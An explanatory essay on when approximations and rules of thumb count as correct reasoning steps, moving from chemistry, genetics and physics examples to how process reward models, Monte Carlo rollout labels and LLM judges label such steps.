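A labeller can test the assumption that "the molecules never collide" against a more accurate equation for gases, but many rules of thumb come with nothing to test them against. For example, a solver who needs to know how much faster a reaction goes at 35 °C than at 25 °C might write "about twice as fast", using the chemists' rule that rates double with every 10 °C of warming.

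We can judge the step by its result, which is whether this reaction does go about twice as fast, or by the rule's reliability, which is whether people who use the rule on reactions like this one usually come close enough. These judgments differ whenever a reliable rule gives a wrong answer or an unreliable one happens to give a right answer. Someone who needs the number once cares about the result, but a teacher cares more about reliability, because the student will use the rule again on other reactions.

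However, the rule's reliability depends on which reactions count as "like this one". The rule does better on common textbook reactions than on reactions in general, and if the group contains only this reaction, reliability depends only on whether the rule was right this time. Philosophers who define knowledge by the reliability of the method behind it call this the generality problem. A labeller can fairly group cases by what the solver could know at the time, such as the type of reaction and the temperature, but not by the measured rate.

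### Cheap, fallible and biased

In *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings* (2007) and earlier papers, the philosopher William Wimsatt describes a heuristic as a method that takes less effort than one that guarantees the answer, but that sometimes fails, and fails in a pattern. The pattern makes it possible to judge a heuristic, because someone who knows the pattern can tell where to distrust the heuristic.

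A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a case from early genetics. Thomas Hunt Morgan and Alfred Sturtevant mapped genes along a chromosome by counting how often two genes that a parent had inherited together were passed on separately. This happens more often when the genes are farther apart. A simple rule adds the frequencies, so if genes A and B separate in 20% of offspring, and B and C in another 20%, then A and C should separate in 40%. But sometimes the chromosome crosses over in both stretches, which puts A and C back together. If the crossovers are independent, the true figure is 32%. The rule is more accurate for small frequencies, such as 2% and 2%, where it gives 4% and the true figure is 3.92%.

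The addition rule overestimates how often distant genes separate but is nearly accurate for close ones. Geneticists used this pattern to build a better model. A labeller can also use it to accept the addition at 2% and question it at 20%, without knowing the right answer.

Some biases are harder to see in a single step. *Reductionist research strategies and their biases* reproduces a list that Wimsatt published in 1980, which includes the bias of describing a relation as if it were a property of one thing. For example, a biologist might call an animal "fit" without naming the environment. The sentence looks complete, so a labeller would have to notice that the environment is missing.

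### Evidence short of proof

The mathematician George Pólya argued in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) that even mathematicians find their results by reasoning that does not prove them. In his basic pattern, if A implies B and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible, especially if B would otherwise have been surprising. He thought such patterns determine whether our confidence should rise or fall, but not by how much.

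One of his examples is Leonhard Euler's sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... A polynomial can be written as a product of factors, one for each of its roots. Euler treated (sin x)/x in the same way, although it isn't a polynomial:

(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)...

Comparing the x² terms on the two sides gives π²/6 for the sum. Euler knew that he hadn't justified the factoring. He checked the result against a value he had calculated numerically, and they agreed to six decimal places. He also tested the method on a series whose sum was already known, and it gave the right answer.

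An annotator for *Hard2Verify* would have to mark Euler's factoring as wrong because it doesn't follow from earlier steps. That verdict is right for a proof, but Euler had good reason to trust the step when he was searching for the answer, and he later found a proof.

### A rule with a threshold

Chemistry students learn a rule of thumb that comes with a number. A weak acid such as acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, releases only some of its hydrogen ions in water. If C is the total concentration of acid, in moles per litre (M), and x is the part that has ionized, then

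Ka = x²/(C − x)

where Ka is a constant, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for acetic acid. Chemists often replace C − x with C, which gives x ≈ √(KaC) and avoids a quadratic equation. The pH is then −log₁₀ x. LibreTexts' *Finding the pH of weak Acids, Bases, and Salts* gives the usual "five percent rule", which rejects the shortcut if x comes out above 5% of C.

| Solution | x as a share of C, by the shortcut | 5% rule | pH by the shortcut | More accurate pH |
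|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid, 0.10 M | 1.3% | Passes | 2.87 | 2.88 |
| Acetic acid, 0.0010 M | 13% | Fails | 3.87 | 3.90 |
| Chlorous acid, 0.10 M | 32% | Fails | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| Hydrogen cyanide, 0.00001 M | 0.7% | Passes | 7.15 | 6.91 |

If the tolerance is 0.05 pH units, the 5% rule is right about the 0.10 M acetic acid and the chlorous acid. It wrongly rejects the estimate for the more dilute acetic acid, where the pH is off by only about 0.03. It also accepts an absurd answer for the hydrogen cyanide, a pH above 7, which would mean that adding an acid had made pure water alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies, which matter at this dilution, and the 5% rule doesn't check that approximation.

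The 5% limit is still a reasonable choice. The shortcut overestimates x by about half the ionized share, so at the limit x is 2.5% too large. Cronk, in *Acid-base equilibria*, puts the resulting error at about 0.01 pH units. LibreTexts advises treating values of Ka as accurate to 5% at best, which also makes x uncertain by about 2.5%, because x depends on the square root of Ka. So up to the limit, the shortcut adds no more error than the tabulated constants may already introduce. But this comparison doesn't determine how accurate the answer needs to be, and Cronk writes that whether the shortcut is adequate "depends on the context".

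Textbooks also differ in how they test the shortcut. University of Calgary's *Equilibrium Calculations* has students divide the concentration by the constant before they start. The shortcut is safe if the result is above 1,000 and rarely works if it is below 100. In between, students should do the 5% check afterwards. A solver who skips the 5% check may therefore have used another check that is just as good.

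A solver who uses the shortcut at 0.0010 M without checking it gets a good enough pH by an unreliable method. A grader would mark the step correct when judging the result but incorrect when judging the method. If the solver had noticed the 13%, worked out that it changes the pH by 0.03 and carried on, the grader should mark both the result and the method "correct".

### A rule that scientists had to correct

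The 5% rule is easy to verify because anyone can solve the quadratic. Biochemists had more trouble finding the right condition for one of their most useful approximations. An enzyme binds a molecule, called the substrate, to form a complex, which then releases a product and frees the enzyme. The steady-state assumption is that, after a short start, the complex forms about as fast as it breaks up. This leads to the Michaelis–Menten equation:

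rate of production = k₂E₀S/(Km + S)

Here E₀ is the total enzyme concentration, S is the substrate concentration, k₂ is the rate at which the complex turns into product, and Km is the substrate concentration at which product forms at half its maximum rate. The assumption is literally false because the amount of complex falls as the substrate runs out.

The customary condition was that the enzyme must be much scarcer than the substrate, or E₀/S₀ ≪ 1, where S₀ is the starting concentration of substrate. Segel and Slemrod (1989), in *The Quasi-Steady-State Assumption*, derived a better one by asking how much substrate disappears before the steady state sets in. The complex takes a time of about 1/[k₁(Km + S₀)] to build up, where k₁ measures how readily enzyme and substrate bind. During that time the substrate disappears at a rate of at most k₁E₀S₀. Multiplying the two and dividing by S₀ gives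 the share of substrate lost, which has to be small:

E₀/(Km + S₀) ≪ 1

Suppose the enzyme and substrate concentrations are equal and Km is nine times as large. The old ratio is 1, which suggests the approximation will fail, but the new ratio is 0.1. Segel and Slemrod simulated this case and found that the approximation works well. The choice of ratio matters because enzyme is usually very scarce in a test tube but often about as plentiful as its substrate in living cells. A labeller who learned the old rule from laboratory work would wrongly mark sound uses of the approximation in cells as errors.

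A published condition can also be too broad. Segel and Slemrod point out that the chemist Keith Laidler had earlier concluded, incorrectly, that the approximation also holds when enzyme greatly outnumbers substrate.

The condition that a parameter be "≪ 1" doesn't specify how small the parameter must be. In *Rigorous estimates for the quasi-steady state approximation of the Michaelis-Menten reaction mechanism*, Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher (2023) note that timescale arguments can't give the size of the error, and that reading "≪ 1" as a fixed number such as 0.01 "misses the point". They prove explicit bounds on the error instead.

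Srivastava, Eilertsen and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy versus Predominance*, propose a stricter standard: the approximation is valid only if it is also more accurate than the other well-known simplifications. That requires E₀ to be small compared with k₂/k₁, which is only part of Km. In one of their examples, E₀ is 1, Km is 101 and k₂/k₁ is 1, so the approximation should be accurate, but another simplification may be more accurate. This standard is useful for choosing a formula but seems too strict for labelling a step, because a step that is within tolerance doesn't become wrong when a better one exists.

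### Exact rules for "much smaller"

Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give "≪" (much less than) exact rules so that a computer could reason with it. In the 1980s, Olivier Raiman built a system in which one quantity could be negligible beside another, close to it, or comparable with it. A program could infer, for example, that if A is negligible beside B and B is comparable with C, then A is negligible beside C.

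Rules like this fail over long chains if the relations are defined by ordinary numerical thresholds. If "close to" means within 1%, a chain of seventy quantities, each close to the one before, can end at twice its starting value. *Order of Magnitude Comparisons of Distance* (Davis, 1999) avoids the problem by treating "much smaller" as "infinitely smaller", so that small quantities never add up to a large one. Nothing physical is infinitely smaller than anything else, but Davis defends the assumption as an idealization, like treating solid objects as perfectly rigid.

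Davis also proves when it does no harm. In a puzzle made of statements such as "A and B are much closer together than C and D", the conclusions are certain to be right if "much closer" means a ratio larger than the number of points. With 200 points and a ratio of 1,000, even 199 of the small distances laid end to end add up to less than the large one.

Davis argues that even without that guarantee, the rough step may be more reliable than other parts of the argument. Suppose someone schedules a couple of hundred computing tasks by judging which will take much longer than others, and the tasks finish in a different order than predicted. The rough reasoning could be at fault, but a bad guess about the length of some task is a more likely cause.

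The LibreTexts page on acids unintentionally shows how a wrong constant can cause a much larger error than an approximation. It calculates the ion concentration, x, in a 0.15 M solution of sodium fluoride. The shortcut gives x ≈ 0.01, which the page rejects because it is 7% of the initial concentration. The quadratic then gives 0.0099, and the page concludes that the shortcut would have been fine. But both calculations use the constant for hydrofluoric acid instead of the constant for the reaction of fluoride with water, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The right value of x is about 0.0000015, so both answers are more than 6,000 times too large. The page does warn readers that some of its numerical examples have problems. A labeller who checked only the approximation would have found an error of a few per cent at most and missed the wrong constant.

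### A missing constant

Some rough arguments leave a number out altogether. The standard example is the physicist G. I. Taylor's estimate of the energy of the first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945. Suppose that the radius R of the fireball at time t depends only on the energy E and the density ρ of the air. The units then allow only one formula:

E = KρR⁵/t²

K is a pure number, so the units don't determine it. The rough estimate assumes without proof that K is near 1, which gives E ≈ ρR⁵/t². Taylor (1950), in *The Formation of a Blast Wave by a Very Intense Explosion. II*, used declassified photographs to find that R⁵/t² was about 6.67 × 10¹³ in metres and seconds. With air at 1.25 kg/m³ and K = 1, the energy is 8.3 × 10¹³ joules, or just under 20,000 tons of TNT. *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test* (2024) lists President Truman's figure of 20,000 tons and a later estimate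 of 22,100.

The result is excellent, but assuming K = 1 is less reliable than this one case suggests. The same reasoning gives a pendulum's period as K√(L/g), where K is 2π. Setting K = 1 would give a one-metre pendulum a period of 0.32 seconds instead of 2.0. Missing constants in simple problems are usually within a factor of ten of 1, though no theorem guarantees it. Setting K = 1 is therefore reasonable in an order-of-magnitude estimate but not when the answer has to be right to within 20%, even though the earlier result was that accurate.

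Taylor's paper calculates the constant K from the equations for a moving gas. K depends on γ, which describes how air stores heat. ThatsMaths' *How Big was the Bomb?* (2014) repeats the popular but mistaken story that he took the constant "to be unity".

| Assumed γ | K | Energy (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.727 | 34,000 |
| 1.30 | 1.167 | 22,900 |
| 1.40 | 0.856 | 16,800 |
| 1.667 | 0.487 | 9,500 |

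Taylor preferred the estimate of 16,800 tons, which he got by assuming that γ keeps its room-temperature value of 1.40 inside the fireball. He wrote that this assumption was "certainly not true", but he expected the heat to lower γ and the intense radiation to raise its apparent value, and he argued that the two effects might cancel. His evidence was that R⁵/t² stayed almost constant while the fireball grew from 20 to 185 metres, as the theory predicted. This is Pólya's pattern, in which a confirmed prediction makes an assumption more credible without proving it. A labeller who saw only the line "γ = 1.40" would not have that evidence.

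### Multiplying guesses

Enrico Fermi watched the same explosion. He dropped scraps of paper before the blast wave reached him, saw how far they moved, and estimated 10,000 tons, about 40% of the modern figure. Physicists call quick calculations like this Fermi estimates. A classic example is estimating how many piano tuners work in Chicago. A solver might guess that the city has a million households, one in twenty has a piano, and each piano needs one tuning a year. If a tuner does four a day on 250 days a year, the city needs 50 tuners.

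Suppose each of the five guesses is typically off by a factor of two, in either direction. If all five errors push the answer the same way, it is off by 2⁵, or 32. But independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale their typical size grows with the square root of their number, so the typical combined error is

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, about 86% of such estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. So a labeller shouldn't mark "one in twenty" as wrong just because the real share is one in ten. But a mistake in combining the guesses should be marked wrong. For example, multiplying by the 250 working days instead of dividing by them would make the answer 62,500 times too large.

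The square root applies only if the errors are independent. A solver who pictures the Chicago of 1900 may imagine too many pianos, tuned too often, by tuners who get through too few in a day. These errors all raise the answer, so little cancels. If all five errors always pushed the answer the same way by the same factor, the typical error would be a factor of 32, and only about half the estimates would fall within a factor of ten.

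A solution that uses one rule repeatedly can seem to contain several estimates when it contains only one. For example, the 10-degree rule assumes that a reaction's rate doubles with each 10 °C rise. Applying it five times, for a reaction warmed from 25 to 75 °C, gives a rate 32 times as fast. If the rate really increases by a factor of 1.6 for each 10 °C, the true figure is about 10.

A shared bias can also do little harm. A solver who doubles every number in the piano calculation overestimates by only a factor of two, because three of the guesses multiply and two divide. A labeller therefore can't tell how much a biased guess matters without seeing where it enters the formula.

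### Testing language models on Fermi problems

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared bias by putting 529 Fermi questions to 15 language models and collecting about 350 answers to each question from each model. Without a shared bias, averaging 30 answers from one model would have reduced the error by 74–79%. The actual reduction was typically 1.7%, so 30 similar answers from one model were hardly better evidence than one. About 91% of the variation in error came from the model's average error on each question, which all its answers to that question shared.

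All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern accounted for only about a sixth of the shared error. The rest varied by question, and different models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction.

In one experiment, the models only listed the factors and a program multiplied them. The answers got worse by about half an order of magnitude, and the share off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Giving the models a list of reference values made the answers even worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the errors came from the choice of factors, not the arithmetic. If so, step labels that mostly check arithmetic would miss the main source of error. The models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

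Tests of this kind score the final number with a generous tolerance. Fortuna and Bertalanič count an answer as right if it is within half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) uses a sliding scale, where A′ is the model's answer and A is the reference:

score = max(0, 1 − ⅓|log₁₀(A′/A)|)

An answer that is off by a factor of ten loses a third of the mark, and one that is off by a factor of 1,000 gets nothing. The paper describes this as giving full marks for the right order of magnitude, but the formula deducts marks for any error, so an answer that is twice the correct value scores 0.90.

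*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, whose answer key gives only a power of ten. A correct answer can therefore differ from the key by a factor of three. The study asks models for a range instead of a single number and finds that they are too confident in the ranges they give. A range is useful in a rough estimate because it shows how much the solver trusts the number.

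None of these scores covers the reasoning steps. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for a short rationale but graded only the number, and one of their prompts told the model to write the number first, so the model could not have used the written rationale to reach it. Under this kind of scoring, an estimate can earn full marks because two bad guesses cancel, while a sensible breakdown of the problem may earn none because one number is badly wrong.

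## Can step labels be produced automatically?

Developers can label a step automatically by testing whether a model can still reach the right final answer after writing it. If the model can, the step was probably sound. This test avoids the slow human checking that *Hard2Verify* needed.

### Finishing the solution many times

Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). To label a step, they cut the solution off just after it and have a model write the rest several times. Each of these continuations is a rollout, and a label based on the share that succeed is a Monte Carlo label. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the two usual versions. If K rollouts end in the answers a₁, a₂, ..., a_K and the reference answer is a*, then

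soft label = (number of rollouts with aₖ = a*) / K

hard label = 1 if aₖ = a* for at least one rollout, and 0 otherwise

If three of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, or "correct".

This works better for approximations than we might expect. Take step 2 of the pendulum solution, "replace sin θ by θ". For question A, most rollouts will go on to use the standard formula and get a period within 1% of the true one, so the step gets a high label if the checker allows that much error. For question B, most rollouts will wrongly put the bob back at its release point, so the step gets a label near zero. The method labels the step correctly for both questions without anyone having to write a rule about small angles.

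Monte Carlo labels also don't depend on whether a step is literally true. If the checker allowed an error of a few per cent, the step "The molecules never collide" would get a high label in a problem about nitrogen at one atmosphere and a low one at 1,000 atmospheres.

### Noise from the model that writes the rollouts

The label also depends on which model finishes the solution. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that a PRM trained on these labels learns how likely that model is to reach the answer rather than whether the step is right.

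A model that is good at catching mistakes can recover from a bad step and reach the right answer, which makes the step look sound. On question B, the model might notice in some rollouts that 20 degrees is a wide swing, then go back and work out the exact period. If this happens in one rollout in ten, a hard label based on eight rollouts will be "correct" for step 2 57% of the time. Xie and colleagues show a similar case from mathematics, in which a solution treats 481 as a prime number although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100.

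The opposite error happens when the rest of the problem is hard. The model fails after a good step, so the step is labelled wrong. Ding and colleagues found that these cases were concentrated in problems the model seldom solved from scratch. This error could easily affect an approximation at the start of a long calculation, where many later mistakes can spoil the answer.

Using a more capable model doesn't remove the noise. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels based on seven models' rollouts with human labels from PRM800K and found that they matched on 61–67% of steps. Labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the human ones slightly more often (65.5%) than those from a general model with 32 billion (63.1%), perhaps because the larger model repaired more of the errors it was given.

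Xie and colleagues therefore use an LLM judge to read every successful rollout. If a later step openly revises the step they are labelling, they count that rollout as a failure. With this change, the labels matched human labels on 67–71% of steps.

The rule could penalize a good habit in physics, where people often solve a simple version of a problem and then add a correction. When a rollout multiplies the small-angle period by 1 + k²/4, it refines step 2, but a judge looking for revisions may treat the correction as a retraction.

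Their other remedy corrects labels during training. They train a PRM on the labels, use it to score all the steps again, and replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. For example, a step with a label of 1 and a score of 0.4 gets a new label of 0.4. They then train again and repeat with a smaller threshold. This assumes that a strong disagreement usually means the label was wrong, which may well hold for common kinds of step but is doubtful for rare ones. If most false equations in the training data are errors, the PRM will tend to give sound approximations low scores too, and this procedure will overwrite their correct labels.

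*SCAN* corrects labels differently, using the rate at which the model solves the whole problem from scratch. The corrected label is the share of successful rollouts after a step divided by this rate, capped at 1. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and succeeds in 30% of rollouts after a certain step, the raw label of 0.3 becomes 0.75. This is fairer because the step has hardly hurt the model's chances. Ding and colleagues use these softer labels only for steps close to the first one from which every rollout fails, since the true error is often a step or two earlier. Steps before that range keep hard labels.

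Both teams report large gains on *ProcessBench*. Its F1 score combines how often a PRM finds the first error in a faulty solution with how often it passes a sound one, and is low if either rate is low. Xie and colleagues raised the average F1 from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 with the judge and 57.4 with both changes. Ding and colleagues raised it from 19.9 to 59.1, using rollouts from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

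These gains are all in mathematics, where the corrected labels agree better with people who look for mathematical mistakes. They don't show how the correction affects labels on approximations. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness is intrinsic to the reasoning and shouldn't depend on which model finishes the solution. We can accept this and still want the verdict on an approximation to depend on the question. A Monte Carlo label varies with both the model and the question, so a method that removes variation due to the model could also remove some of the variation due to the question.

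### The answer key sets the tolerance

None of these corrections helps if the answer key makes every rollout fail. Suppose question A still allows an error of 1%, but the checker accepts only answers within 0.2% of the true period, 2.022 s. The small-angle formula gives 2.007 s, so every rollout that uses it fails and step 2 gets a label of 0. Dividing that label by the model's success rate still gives 0.

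The answer key may also rely on an approximation. If its author used the small-angle formula, the reference answer is 2.007 s, and a solver who works out the true period is marked wrong. The Monte Carlo label would then count against the step that introduced the more accurate formula.

Something like this happened in one of the tests that physicists rechecked for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. The question concerned a simple model of a polymer, a chain of n links of length ℓ. It asked what force pulls the ends together when the chain is thermally isolated. The reference answer is proportional to the distance x between the ends. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same expression multiplied by

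exp(3x²/2n²ℓ²)

and added that for very small x this reduces to the simple law. When the ends are a tenth of the chain's full length apart, the extra factor is 1.015. The automatic grader marked the answer wrong, although the physicist who reviewed it found that it agreed with the reference once the limit was taken.

For four of the six tests in the same study, the reviewers examined 250 questions on which the automatic graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. They blamed the question or its reference solution in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 12.

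An unstated assumption counted as a defect in the question if the answer depended on it and a solver couldn't infer it with certainty. For example, one question asked whether a weakly damped particle can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than a critically damped one, whose damping is just strong enough to prevent oscillation. The answer in the key, "no", is right only if "return" means settling there without overshooting. Another question asked for the energy of a model magnet without specifying which of two common spin conventions it used, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

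With a key like that, a rollout that reaches the right answer counts as a failure. Every step then gets a label of 0, even if the reasoning is flawless. A solution that went wrong at the first step would get the same labels, so the labels alone would not reveal the problem.

The 250 cases came from questions that a strong model had apparently failed, so we shouldn't apply their defect rate to all physics questions. But the 143 defective questions are already 28% of the 502 questions in the four tests. The reviewers' verdicts were somewhat uncertain. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and initially disagreed about the source of the error in 56. In 34 of these, they disagreed only about whether the error lay in the question or the grader, but in the other 22 they disagreed about whether the model was wrong.

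### Keeping only the labels that agree

A developer can also have an LLM judge label each step directly, given the question, the solution so far and often a reference solution. Unlike rollouts, the judge can reject a bad step even when the final answer is still correct. But like a human annotator, it may base its standard for an acceptable approximation on the reference solution.

Zhang and colleagues combined judges with rollouts in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Their method, consensus filtering, keeps a training example only if the judge and the Monte Carlo label agree. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, the resulting PRM had an average F1 of 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, while the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* had 31.5. Some of that difference may come from the amount of training data, which was about 1.5 million examples for Zhang and colleagues'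 PRM and 445,000 for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM.

Filtering by agreement removes many mistakes made by either labeller, but it could have odd effects on steps that use approximations. Suppose the rollouts give the right labels for step 2 of the pendulum solution, "correct" for A and "incorrect" for B. The judge's labels then determine whether each of these stays in the training data.

| How the judge treats "sin θ = θ" | Question A | Question B |
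|---|---|---|
| Always rejects it | Dropped | Kept as "incorrect" |
| Always accepts it | Kept as "correct" | Dropped |
| Considers what the question needs | Kept as "correct" | Kept as "incorrect" |

A strict judge always labels the small-angle step an error, and a lenient judge always labels it sound. A PRM trained on the strict judge's labels could learn that the step is wrong wherever it occurs. To learn that the correct label depends on the question, a PRM needs examples of both labels, which it gets only if the judge already takes the question into account.

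### A process reward model for physics

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (*PhysPRM*, 2026) used both a judge and rollouts to build a PRM for physics that writes a short critique of each step, followed by a verdict and an error type. To make the training data, they had several models solve about 12,500 problems, from middle-school to university level. They kept all the solutions with wrong answers and a sample of those with right ones.

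Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each solution step by step and stopped at the first error. Its prompt included the reference solution, a warning that other routes might be valid, and an instruction to rely on its own reasoning instead of matching the reference. When it labeled a step incorrect, a further prompt instructed it to choose one of four error categories. The table gives some of the examples for each category and the number of such errors in the training data.

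| Category | Examples | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a physical mechanism | Using a small-angle approximation for a large angle; conserving energy although friction does work | 6,304 |
| Analysing the physical state | Neglecting significant friction; adding a force that doesn't exist | 4,674 |
| Understanding the physical process | Thinking that a projectile's horizontal motion affects its vertical motion | 4,620 |
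| Calculating | Algebra slips; mixing metres and centimetres | 4,149 |

Unlike the list for *LSR-Ben*, this one has a category that clearly includes bad approximations. But it doesn't define a "large" angle or "significant" friction. Gemini also saw the list only after deciding that the step was incorrect, so the list couldn't guide that decision, and the prompt for the decision doesn't mention approximations. The published counts don't separate approximations used outside their valid range from plain misuses of a law among the 6,304 errors in the first category.

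Dong and colleagues then ran four rollouts for each step that Gemini had labeled incorrect, and kept that label only if none of the rollouts reached the reference answer.

This protects well against false alarms. Suppose Gemini rejects the small-angle step in question A because 20 degrees sounds large. If the checker allows a 1% error, rollouts from that step will usually reach an acceptable period, and the false alarm then disappears from the data. If each rollout has a 70% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

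The filter also removes real errors, however. If 30% of rollouts recover from a certain error, the chance that all four fail is

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

so only 24% of such errors stay in the data. The ones that disappear are those that a model can notice and repair, and bad approximations may often be among them, because a later step can put back what an earlier one left out. A PRM trained on what remains would see relatively few of them. On hard problems, false alarms are also more likely to survive. If only 10% of rollouts succeed even after a sound step, 66% of the false alarms stay.

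The filter misses any wrong step that Gemini accepts, such as a bad approximation, because Dong and colleagues ran rollouts only on the steps Gemini rejected.

To test their PRM, PhysPRM, Dong and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,962 examples and had people check the labels. PhysPRM had an F1 of 89.0, compared with 76.8 for the mathematics PRM that Zhang and colleagues had trained with consensus filtering. This F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect steps, so we can't compare it with the *ProcessBench* figures. PhysPRM wrongly reported an error in about 7.5% of the examples that had none.

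The benchmark and the training data came from the same pipeline, with the same filter and Gemini as the judge. Human checkers could correct or discard the examples they saw, but they couldn't restore errors that the filter had already removed. PhysPRM had learned from examples selected this way and the mathematics PRM had not, so part of the 12-point gap may reflect familiarity with the pipeline. Familiarity with the problems themselves probably doesn't explain it, because PhysPRM still scored 89.7 to the mathematics PRM's 72.1 on PHYBench, one of the benchmark's five sources, which wasn't a source of the training data.

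Using PhysPRM to choose the best of eight solutions provides more independent evidence. Compared with the average solution, this raised the eight tested models' accuracy by 4.4 to 8.9 points, averaged over seven sets of physics problems. The labels therefore carry useful information about physics, but more accurate final answers don't show how PhysPRM treats approximations.

The defective answer keys can also cause sound steps to be labeled wrong. The physicists who rechecked the leading tests found a faulty question or reference solution in at least 18 of 100 randomly chosen questions from UGPhysics, one of those tests. More than 3,000 of PhysPRM's roughly 30,000 training examples come from UGPhysics. If a reference answer is wrong, Gemini may reject a sound step because it conflicts with that answer, and all four rollouts may then fail to match it. The filter would confirm the error because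 both checks rely on the same key.

### Checks by software

Ordinary software can do some of this checking without a model's judgment. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) does this for engineering with 150 small programs that each generate a problem and solve it step by step, so the correct value of every intermediate quantity is known. Experts in each field checked all the programs. The software compares a model's final answer with the right one, searches the solution for the intermediate quantities, and recalculates any arithmetic shown there. An LLM judge assesses only the quantities that the software can't find.

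The software is usually right when it flags a miscalculation. Experts examined 189 of its arithmetic objections and confirmed 171 of them. It flagged a miscalculation in 23.2% of one model's solutions that had a correct answer.

It is less good at recognising a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference. In one problem, a flowing liquid has velocity u = −xy in one direction and v = x² − 2y² in the other, and the task is to find the vorticity, a measure of local spin, at the point (1.3, 1.1). The reference solution calculates two slopes, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. A model simplified the algebra first, found that the vorticity is 3x everywhere, and multiplied 3 by 1.3. Its derivation was correct and shorter, but it scored only one third for its working because it included only one of the three reference quantities.

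The LLM judge had correctly ruled that this solution didn't need the two slopes. Gull and colleagues still gave no credit for that ruling, because the judge made it too often. In a test with 88 false values that no solution had stated, it ruled that 22 were not needed. An approximation could lose marks as the shortcut did. The software checks for each intermediate value to within 0.5%, so a solver whose approximation shifts one of them by 1% may get no credit for it, even if the final answer is close enough.

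A wrong rule can also pass if the numbers are right. Engineers calculate the flow in an open channel from its hydraulic radius, which is the area A of the flowing water divided by the length P of the channel wall that it touches. Gull and colleagues took a correct solution and changed one formula, so that the step read

R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m

The formula is written upside down, but the numbers follow the right rule, since 6.48 is the area and 7.5 is the length. The arithmetic is correct, and every intermediate value and the final answer match, so the step passed every software check.

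Gull and colleagues planted 60 conceptual mistakes of this kind, and the software caught none. LLM judges did only a little better, although they had the reference steps to compare with. Grok 4.6 caught 22 of the 60, GPT-5 caught 20 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8. None of the judges objected to the same steps in their original form, so in this test they missed a lot but raised no false alarms. PRMs had the opposite problem. When the best of three PRMs objected to a step in a solution with a correct answer, it was wrong about three times in four. (Sun and colleagues found the reverse for *LSR-Ben*, where LLM judges over-reported errors and PRMs missed them, so neither kind of labeller has a fixed bias that we could simply correct for.)

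The result of the arithmetic check would depend on how the solver writes the approximation. The software skips equations that contain symbols, so it doesn't check "sin θ = θ" in either pendulum question. If the solver puts in the numbers and writes "sin 20° = 0.349", the software would probably flag a miscalculation, because the sine is 0.342. It would probably accept "1/√(1 − 0.01²) = 1", because 1 is a correct rounding of 1.00005, even though this step makes a moving object's kinetic energy zero. The wrong final answer would at least show that something had failed.

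Approximations may rarely cause trouble in these problems. Experts labelled every step of 300 solutions for the project, and 175 of the 178 wrong steps they found in solutions with correct answers were calculation errors. Many of the questions state which formula to use, and the programs choose numbers that suit the physics. In a problem about a thin film of liquid running down a surface, for example, the program redraws its numbers until the flow is slow enough for the formula to hold, so a solver doesn't need to check whether it applies.

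## What does training on step labels teach a model?

A wrong label in a test set distorts one score, but in training it can change how a model solves later problems. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution gets a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* compares each reward r with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

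advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If the labels are slightly biased against one method, the model therefore shifts towards the other methods it sampled.

### From step scores to a reward

Developers have to turn a PRM's step scores into a reward. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores to rank whole solutions, and also tried taking the lowest score. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a PRM for the sciences, adds the scores and subtracts a fixed penalty for each step. Suppose a PRM gives ordinary steps 0.95 and doubtful ones 0.3. The table shows the result for a five-step solution, leaving out the penalty.

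| Rule | No doubtful steps | One doubtful step | Three doubtful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 4.75 | 4.10 | 2.80 |

One doubtful step cuts the reward by about two-thirds under the product or the minimum. More doubtful steps reduce the product further but don't change the minimum. A doubtful step lowers the sum less, but a solver can make up for it by adding an unnecessary sound step, so the penalty for length is useful. When Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to choose among solutions, the product and the minimum did almost equally well (78.2% and 77.6% right). They note that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions.

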